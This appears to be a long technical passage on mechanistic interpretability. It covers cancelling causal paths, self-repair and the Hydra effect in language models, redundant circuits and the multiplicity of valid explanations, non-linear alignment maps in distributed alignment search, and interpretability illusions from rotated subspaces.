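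*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, than neurons did. This is some evidence against using neurons as the unit of explanation, but AlexNet is old, and the result is compatible with Cammarata's account, in which later changes in architecture made neurons easier to interpret.

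*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to Goodfire with a more serious objection, that the difficulty of interpretation depends on which prompts we study. One of the original reasons for reverse-engineering models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had thought to test. Descriptions that fit neurons well on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

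Cammarata's claim is about how easy each neuron is to understand, while the measurements by inneratom-ai are about how many neurons a model uses at once, so both can be right. No person could follow 286,000 neurons for a single token, even if every one had a clear label. Cammarata proposes having AI agents run the experiments and test the explanations at scale. That might make a complete explanation possible even if it is large, but people would have to rely on other AI systems to read it.

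## Redundant pathways and competing explanations

Most circuit searches change one part of a network at a time and keep the parts whose change affects the output. This assumes that any part contributing to the output will show an effect. Causal discovery, the branch of statistics that infers from data which variables cause which, relies on a similar assumption that effects don't cancel out, so a real causal link always leaves a visible dependence between the two variables. Researchers in that field call this assumption "faithfulness", which is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful.

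### Paths that cancel

Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, show how the assumption fails with three variables, each with its own independent noise N:

X₁ = N₁
X₂ = aX₁ + N₂
X₃ = bX₁ + cX₂ + N₃

X₁ affects X₃ directly, with strength b, and through X₂, with strength ac. If each noise term has a variance of 1, the covariance of X₁ and X₃ is b + ac. With a = 2, c = 3 and b = −6 this is zero, so the two variables look unrelated even though two paths connect them. Intervening on X₁ doesn't reveal the paths either, because X₃ has the same distribution whatever value we give X₁.

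The usual defence is that exact cancellation would be very unlikely if the coefficients were random. Mazaheri and colleagues reply that evolved and engineered systems are not random. Cells, for example, often have compensating pathways that keep one gene's activity steady when another gene fails.

Training doesn't choose weights at random either, and a task can require two paths to cancel exactly. In the earlier network for the larger of two numbers, the hidden units hold 2, 0 and 8 on the input (5, 3), and the network outputs half their sum, 5. If we raise the second input to 4, the units hold 1, 0 and 9, and the output is still 5. The second input affects the output through both the difference and the sum, and when it is the smaller number these two effects must cancel, because the larger number doesn't depend on the smaller one. In a task where the first number is always larger, changing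 the second input would never reveal either path.

Trained networks also lack the noise that helps statistical methods tell direct links from indirect ones. In the three-variable model, N₂ makes X₂ vary even when X₁ is fixed, but the input to a trained network determines every activation, so observation alone can't show which activations affect which.

Mazaheri and colleagues propose a weaker assumption that still holds when paths cancel. A change in a variable only has to show up in the variables it reaches by a single path, such as X₂ in the example. Once we hold X₂ fixed, only the direct path to X₃ is left, and raising X₁ by 1 lowers X₃ by 6. They prove that holding enough variables fixed at once recovers the whole causal graph. The number needed grows with the number of separate paths. Two neurons on either side of a 4,096-neuron layer can have 4,096 separate paths between them, so we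 might have to set 4,097 neurons at once. That would be hopeless with genes, but we can do it in a single run of a network. Researchers already know a network's wiring, though, and want to know which connections matter for a behaviour. To find out, they still have to decide which neurons to hold fixed and at what values.

### Models that compensate for damage

Cancellation in language models is usually partial, and some of it appears only after an ablation, as with the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for similar behaviour in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured two quantities for each layer:

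- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer.
- The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information.

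When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, later layers made up for the loss in two ways. Attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before, which they named the Hydra effect, and late MLP layers that normally push the top answer down did so less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation, and nearly all of that compensation came from the MLPs. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, can't be the general explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produced backup heads.

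*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the experiment to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. It defines self-repair as how much less the right token's logit falls when a head is ablated than we would expect from the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

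Part of the effect involves no backup at all. Before a model converts its residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

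Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, which looks like self-repair of 0.29 although no later component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda offer a rough estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. How often the divisor shrinks also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases with resampling and in every case with zero ablation.

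Another part of the repair comes from neurons that were already opposing the head. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes that response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairer among the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons usually differed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

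Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can still work despite imperfect self-repair. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair shrinks their measured effects. But a search may wrongly keep or drop components near the threshold.

These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found opposition between layers in newer models without damaging them first. They compared what consecutive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2. If two vectors of equal length have this similarity, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart mostly didn't oppose each other. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern, so GPT-2,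 the source of many of the best-known circuits, may be a poor guide to other models in this respect.

Models learn this opposition during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of pretraining, but it had appeared by 21% and then strengthened. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote something similar in its place. They caution that this replacement may have a separate cause, since removing a contribution puts the model in a state it never normally reaches.

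The correction depends on the direction of the change. Along many of the directions in which a layer writes most strongly, the next layer's response was close to −1 times the change, which nearly cancels it. Along others it was about +0.5, which amplifies the change. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. If they are right, some features affect the next layer but have almost no effect on the output.

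### Two copies of one bit

Redundancy can also be complete, as in the earlier network with two identical sub-circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a very small case, in which the input X is 0 or 1 and two internal nodes both copy it:

A = X
B = X
Y = A or B

We can keep neither node, one of them or both, and set whatever we leave out to 0. The table shows whether each circuit gives the same output as the network.

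| Nodes kept | Ordinary inputs | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No |
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three circuits pass on ordinary inputs: node A alone, node B alone, and both together. If we prefer the smallest circuit, A and B tie. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. Interventions on single nodes favour the circuit with both nodes, because only that circuit predicts all the results.

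Whether intervening on A changes the output depends on the direction of the intervention. Setting A to 1 when X is 0, which is an interchange intervention with X = 1 as its source, changes the output. Setting A to 0 when X is 1, as an ablation would, has no effect because B is still 1.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this failure to an old problem in philosophy. Under a counterfactual test, one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle together, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so neither throw counts as a cause. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's is only a backup, and its effect appears once we prevent Suzy's throw. The backup heads in GPT-2 are like Billy's late rock, so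 researchers can find them by ablating the regular heads first. When two components act like rocks that land together, removing either one leaves the outcome unchanged, so researchers have no such clue about where to look.

Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off, which is enough to find both A and B but isn't enough in every case. Suppose three nodes copy X and the output follows the majority. Switching a single node on or off never changes the output, so a search that scores nodes one at a time would find none of them. We would have to change two together, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable in a real network.

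Nobody had demonstrated this kind of exact overdetermination in a large language model when Mueller wrote. Components with similar functions usually have additive effects, so each still makes a measurable difference. But circuit searches discard effects below a threshold, so if twenty heads contribute equally to a behaviour, a search might drop all of them.

An event can also have no counterfactual effect on the final outcome of a causal chain it starts. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The boulder's effects again cancel, because it endangers the hiker by one path and prompts the escape by another.

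A search that keeps only the parts of a network that affect the final answer will miss parts that affect an intermediate feature but not the answer. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, included a feature for "next item in a sequence" but nothing that fed into it. Mueller searched again with that feature's activation as the target. The new circuit led from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of number lists, and then to detectors of increasing sequences. It also included features for citation brackets, probably because the data contained many citations. Including the causes of every intermediate feature would soon make a circuit too large to read.

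### Counting every explanation of a small network

The two-node network has three candidate explanations on ordinary inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts the candidates in trained networks that are small enough to search exhaustively. Its first example is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The researchers tried both of the field's main strategies.

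The "where-then-what" approach finds circuits first and then interprets them. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose value matches the neuron's activation. They found an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

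"What-then-where" starts with an algorithm. For this network, the researchers chose two formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%. They found perfect alignments for both formulas, 159 in total.

Larger networks had far more explanations. The researchers varied the width of the hidden layers and left out networks for which they found no explanation at all. The medians were:

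| Neurons per hidden layer | Circuit interpretations | Perfect alignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. The true numbers of interpretations are higher because this part of the search skipped the larger circuits to save time.

Stricter conditions helped only a little. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation either, and it is hard to see why a completely different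 explanation should be ruled out for having one extra neuron.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which have ten neurons in total, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

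### Which rivals are real?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some explanations that count as incompatible are the same account in different notation. In another XOR network, four of 56 formulas had perfect alignments. One reads "not both, and at least one", and another reads "not (both or neither)". These two use the same neurons, and each intermediate variable in one is the negation of a variable in the other. The remaining two formulas add a redundant check of whether at least one input is 1. All four describe the network as computing whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combining the results. They differ in where they locate "at least one", because either of two neurons can represent it, and an explanation could simply report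 that.

Other competing explanations remain only because the test is weak. The logic-gate interpretations had to match the network's activations on ordinary inputs, without any interventions on the neurons. One circuit had 24 valid interpretations, including two that differ only in the output neuron. If P and Q are the two neurons that feed it, one interpretation makes the output "not P" and the other makes it "Q and not P". They disagree only when P and Q are both low, which no ordinary input produces. Taking P's value from a run on (0, 1) and Q's from a run on (1, 1) would create that state and show which gate fits. The 85 circuits likewise passed only a test of sufficiency. Applying the same interventions to the circuit and the network, as Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires, should eliminate circuits that omit a working alternative path.

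*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that adding tests can shrink but never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly. It is hard to know which tests to add, because a redundant path in a large network may be active only in some contexts. Even perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rules out very few explanations if the alignment maps are unrestricted.

We could also accept that several explanations remain. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses sympathetically, an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network.

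A partial explanation may be good enough for predicting what a network does but useless for removing a dangerous ability. In the two-node network, "A carries the answer" predicts every ordinary output correctly, but removing A would not disable the behaviour, because the other path is enough on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, which here would be "either path is enough". This advice also suits people who believe that a network implements one true algorithm, since they need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

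It is unclear how far the counts from toy networks carry over to language models, where nobody can enumerate the candidate explanations. Toy networks trained on many tasks had fewer explanations, but larger networks had more. Language models learn far more tasks and are also much larger, so these results don't show whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

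For some purposes we don't need to choose among explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* asks whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it may be. If they do, we could study a small model and apply the results to a large one. The method has three steps:

1. Make a variant of the first network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.
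2. Check whether the first network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the second network's. Similarity here means how well a linear function converts one set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat with new variants and with the two networks' roles reversed.

If the networks share an interpretation, the variant should win about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant always wins, the score is 0.

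The researchers first tested this on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same program had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method also detects degrees of similarity.

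They then tested models on indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but models in one family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. The test on known algorithms is better evidence because its networks varied in architecture.

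The method can also compare tasks. GPT-2's activations when predicting ordinary text scored 0.48 against its circuit for naming parts of speech. The score was higher when GPT-2 was predicting closing brackets or sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but not when it was predicting articles or prepositions.

The method never specifies an algorithm, but it needs a correct circuit to make the variants, and redundancy can lead us to choose the wrong circuit. Suppose we took A alone as the circuit in the two-node network. We would then allow any change to B, but a variant with B fixed at 1 outputs 1 for every input and no longer does the task.

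## The assumption that variables are encoded linearly

Redundancy is one reason several explanations can fit the same network. Another is that we can choose the coordinates in which we describe it. The theory of causal abstraction allows us to re-express a layer's activations through any invertible function before we look for a high-level variable in that layer. Standard DAS tries only rotations, which amounts to assuming that networks store variables along straight directions.

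### Three hypotheses about encoding

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses about how networks encode variables, each of which permits a different kind of alignment map.

| Hypothesis | Where a variable can be | Alignment map |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged basis | In a set of neurons | None (the identity function) |
| Linear representation | In a set of directions within a layer | A rotation |
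| Non-linear representation | In any function of the activations | Any invertible function |

In a layer with two neurons, for example, a variable might be h₁, the weighted sum 0.94h₁ − 0.34h₂ (which recovers an input of the rotated "and" network), or h₁ + h₂².

The evidence that single neurons are special is mostly indirect. For example, unusually large activations line up with individual neurons. The argument for directions is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can read off a direction in one step. Sceptics reply that networks compute non-linear functions, so we have no reason to expect in advance that every variable will be encoded linearly.

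### Any algorithm fits any network

Dropping the restriction to rotations has a drastic consequence. Take a network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, some alignment map makes the two match under every interchange intervention, including recursive swaps and swaps with several sources. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
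2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. At every layer, and for each possible answer, some activation vector makes the network clearly prefer that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

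Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability one if we ignore rounding, even though this assumption sounds the least plausible. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The hand-built equality network violates the assumption because (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set every hidden unit to zero, so no map could recover the first object from the hidden units. The third assumption can fail in language models because some tokens may be impossible to output, though this seems to be rare.

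A small lookup table shows how the proof works. Suppose the task is to report x₁, given two inputs x₁ and x₂ that are each 0 or 1. The network's hidden layer copies the inputs, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the output is 1 if h₁ is above 0.5. The algorithm takes a detour. Its one intermediate variable, V, is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. It outputs V when x₂ is 0 and the opposite of V when x₂ is 1. This always gives the right answer, but the network computes nothing like V. We can still build a map that finds it:

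1. Number the four hidden states from 1 to 4, and write each state's number in both of the new coordinates. So (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), (0, 1) becomes (2, 2), (1, 0) becomes (3, 3) and (1, 1) becomes (4, 4).
2. Align V with the first coordinate. V is 0 if that coordinate holds 1 or 4, and 1 if it holds 2 or 3.
3. List the mixed pairs that swaps create. Copying the first coordinate from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0) gives (2, 1), for instance. No ordinary run produces a mixed pair, so we can translate it back into any unused hidden state.
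4. For each mixed pair, work out the algorithm's answer and choose a hidden state that makes the network give it.

There are twelve mixed pairs. Here are four of them:

| Base | Source | Mixed pair | Algorithm's answer | Hidden state we choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | (5, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 0 | (−2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | 0 | (−3, 0) |

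With all twelve filled in, IIA is 100%. No rotation could achieve this, because for the swap in the first row, copying along a single rotated direction raises h₁ by at most 0.5, which doesn't pass the threshold, and copying the whole layer leaves h₁ at 0.

The table does nearly all the computation. It records V, computes the algorithm's answer, and puts the network in a state that can only produce that answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under corresponding interventions doesn't show where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

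The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to record earlier variables. Because different inputs always have different activations, each code identifies its input. There are always enough hidden states, because there are only countably many swaps but uncountably many states that produce a given answer.

Whether the network solves the task hardly affects the IIA. The network's own answers count only when the base and the source are the same input, which is the case for 4 of the 16 swaps here and 1 in n swaps for n inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a network that got all of them wrong could still have an IIA of 99.9%.

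### Maps that a search can find

A lookup table is an extreme case, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds similar maps in practice. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a RevNet, a neural network that can run backwards. Each layer splits a vector into two halves, adds a learned function of the first half to the second, and then adds a learned function of the updated second half to the first. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original vector.

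They first repeated the 2023 experiment on hierarchical equality. With rotations, IIA for the equality verdicts again fell substantially in the later layers, which had suggested that the network combines the verdicts early on. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complex map, even an untrained network reached an IIA of over 80% in its first layer. As training went on, the IIA of simpler maps gradually rose to similar levels.

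The algorithm that carries forward only the first object stayed at about 50% IIA with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. The RevNet could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with an IIA above 99% on them, but with 1.28 million examples its IIA never passed 55%. Training had brought the network's states for inputs with the same verdicts close together, so a map that recovers the first object has to separate nearly identical states. In the first layer, the two closest such states in the sample were about 0.0006 apart, compared with 0.011 for the closest states from inputs with different verdicts.

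The clearest evidence comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers chose. Each network receives three pairs of objects. P, Q and R mean that the two objects in the first, second and third pair, respectively, are equal. The answer is yes if P and Q are both true or Q and R are both true. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either holds. Another computes "Q" and "P or R", then checks whether both hold. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to carry the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to carry the second algorithm's. They then searched that layer in each network for both algorithms.

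| Algorithm built into the network | Rotation, right algorithm | Rotation, wrong algorithm | RevNet, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | about 100% | about 75% | close to 100% |
| Q, "P or R" | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The researchers could tell the two algorithms apart using rotations but not using the RevNet. The test favours rotations, because the researchers had put the variables into separate neurons. But it shows that a flexible map can find an algorithm in a network that was trained to use a different one.

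The researchers found the same thing in four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using a simple algorithm for identifying indirect objects. The algorithm's only variable is whether the giver is the first or second of the two people named. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet with a RevNet on the middle layer, IIA was about 100% for untrained models of all four sizes. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models scored lower than their untrained versions, possibly because their activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to reach.

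In the 410-million-parameter model, the results depended on how complex the map was:

- An eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.
- A four-layer RevNet was similar, apart from a dip at step 1,000.
- RevNets with one or two layers became perfect only later in training.
- Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

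Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the last result shows the trained model encodes the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task.

### Does generalisation expose a bad map?

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a search can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Our lookup table has no entries for inputs that weren't used to build it, and Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

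One of their experiments supports this reading. In the main Pythia tests, the training and test data shared no sentences but could share names. When the researchers tested on names that were not in the training data, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the RevNet was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. A high IIA in an untrained model may therefore depend on the map memorising particular names.

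Testing on new inputs can catch a map that memorises, but it may not catch one that carries out a step of the algorithm for the network. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the RevNet matched each network to the wrong algorithm even though the test inputs were new random vectors. The map had probably learned a general rule for computing "P or R" from the activations, which would work on new vectors too.

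Researchers had already had a similar argument about probes. A complex probe can predict a property very accurately because it computes the property itself, while a simple one can miss information that is present. Sutter and colleagues list four remedies from that debate:

- Check how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and discount its accuracy accordingly.
- Report accuracy for probes of increasing complexity instead of choosing one.
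- Measure how briefly the labels can be described once we have the activations, counting the description of the probe as part of the cost.
- Train the probe without labels.

None of these settled the matter, because nobody knew how complex a probe should be. The problem is worse for alignment maps because they don't only read activations, as probes do, but also write new ones, so they can put the network into a state that produces the desired answer.

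The second remedy still seems useful here. The Pythia results show that the complexity needed for a perfect match falls as the model learns the task, which a single score would not reveal. Another option is to limit how much a map can stretch vectors, as well as what form it takes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines a representation using linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so these maps can't turn a tiny difference between activations into a large one. But neither remedy determines which maps we should allow.

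### Variables that a rotation can miss

We could avoid the problem by always using rotations, if networks encoded everything linearly. Whether they do depends partly on what "linearly" means.

Language models arrange the months in a circle. If each month is 30 degrees further round than the last, with January at 30 degrees, then February is at 60 degrees and October at 300. Both have a cosine of 0.5, so a single direction can fail to tell two months apart. The plane of the circle has two directions, which together distinguish all the months. Sutter and colleagues cite such circles as evidence of non-linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the same finding as a linear feature with more than one dimension. The second description is the relevant one for DAS, because a rotation can isolate a plane as easily as a line.

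*Arithmetic in the Wild* confirms this in its study of how Llama adds months. It trained pairs of probes on plain sums to read sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T), where n is the total and T is the period. Each pair picks out a circle on which totals repeat every T steps. It then used the probes to write new totals into questions about months. For "four months after March", the total is 7 and the answer is July, so writing in a total of 6 should produce June. These changes usually moved the model's predictions towards the intended month, although the new signal had to be ten times its natural strength. DAS had captured the total in a linear subspace of at most 16 dimensions, even though the code is curved. A swap copies the whole subspace at once, so its success doesn't show how the values are arranged inside, and separate probes were needed to find the circles.

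Codes based on magnitude are a real problem for rotations. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. According to Geiger and colleagues, the direction of a vector in these networks stores which symbol occurred, and its order of magnitude stores the position. Here is a simplified version with two symbols, A and B, each with its own direction. The first symbol in a sequence has size 1 and the second has size 0.1:

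- "AB" is (1, 0.1)
- "BA" is (0.1, 1)
- "AA" is (1.1, 0)

Copying the second symbol of "BA" into "AB" should give "AA", so the first number has to rise by 0.1 and the second fall by 0.1. But the source has a lower first number and a higher second number than the base, so this change would move the base directly away from the source. A swap along rotated directions can only move the base towards the source or leave it where it is, so no rotation can carry out this swap, however many dimensions we allow. A non-linear map could do it by decoding the sizes like the digits of a number.

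Nobody has yet shown that a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no example, but they expect researchers to have to deal with more complex geometries, and they cite two 2026 studies, one by Karkada and colleagues and one by Wurgaft and colleagues. Non-linear variants of DAS did better than rotations on the "country" variable in Llama, but they might have either found a non-linear variable or computed part of it themselves.

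A code can also look non-linear because we are searching for the wrong variable. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a small transformer trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear code for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. The colour of the player about to move changes every turn, so a piece's colour is a non-linear combination of ownership and whose turn it is. Researchers who moved to a more flexible map instead would have missed the better high-level model.

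### When does a system implement an algorithm?

Philosophers raised the same difficulty long before it came up for neural networks. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever we can map the system's states onto the program's states, then almost anything runs almost any program. Searle's best-known example was a wall that runs a word processor. David Chalmers replied that a stricter definition avoids the problem. It requires separate parts of the system to correspond to separate parts of the computation, and their causal relations to match, even in situations that never arise.

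Geiger and colleagues make this requirement precise by proposing that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some bijective translation. They acknowledge that the theorem by Sutter and colleagues is an even stronger triviality argument, because it shows that even when causes must match, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

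They illustrate the worry with a small circuit for hierarchical equality. One component, D₁, checks whether the first pair is equal, but nothing uses the result. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. If we define a new variable that is true when D₁ and D₂ agree, it is true exactly when the second pair is equal. In these coordinates, the circuit is the familiar two-step algorithm. But to set the first verdict to "equal", we have to fix D₁ and rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. Most people would hesitate to say that this circuit compares the two verdicts.

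Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. For them, causal explanation means being able to control a system and to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. With the translated model, we can answer all such questions about the algorithm's variables perfectly, and we can set each variable without disturbing the others. But they think we still lack a good explanation of the circuit's behaviour. We usually want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, after further training, or on a task with no sharp boundaries. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by the two-step algorithm, we expect the child to manage with arrows as well. This is reasonable only if the child's way of comparing pairs extends to arrows, so it matters how the system implements the algorithm.

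They think this partly justifies linear maps. A variable stored in a form the system uses is more likely to take the right value on new inputs, and linear codes are easy for later layers to read. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues that used only linear maps. It found that locating causal variables helped predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

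This is a sensible account of why some true claims about implementation are worthless as explanations, but we can't use it to decide which maps to allow. When Sutter and colleagues tested the trained Pythia model on new names, the RevNet did better than the rotation. If generalisation were the only criterion, we should prefer the RevNet, even though the same kind of map matched networks to the wrong algorithm in the experiment with P, Q and R. We could demand harder tests, with new kinds of input rather than just new examples, but how hard they should be depends on what we want to predict. Geiger and colleagues would probably accept this, since they think good explanations depend on their users' aims.

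We also can't count on the bad maps being too hard to learn. Geiger and colleagues note that multi-layer reversible networks failed to learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees. The networks did fail for the algorithm that carries forward the first object, but they learned nearly perfect maps for the equality verdicts.

Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Linear maps are reasonable where we have independent reasons to expect linear encoding, and elsewhere we have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even rotations and other linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use.

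## Interventions that create the behaviour they appear to reveal

A layer with two coordinates is enough to show how a rotation can mislead. Suppose coordinate d differs between the base and source inputs but no later layer uses it, while coordinate s controls the output but has the same value on both inputs. The layer's activations (d, s) are (−1, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source.

Swapping d alone gives (1, 0), and the output stays the same because s is still 0. Swapping s alone changes nothing because s is 0 in both inputs, so swapping both also gives (1, 0). Swapping along the diagonal, the direction halfway between the two axes, has a different effect. Matching the source's position along that direction moves the base by 1 in each coordinate, to (0, 1). This turns a difference in d into a difference in s, which changes the output through a path that neither input used.

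DAS scores a direction only by whether swapping activations along it changes the output as the high-level model predicts, so the search can select a diagonal like this one if the swap produces the predicted change.

### A working swap in a layer that hardly matters

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, d is a disconnected direction and s is a dormant one. They demonstrate it with a toy network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

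h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Copying the third unit from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Copying the component along the diagonal of the first two units instead gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two interventions have identical effects for every pair of inputs, so they always have the same IIA.

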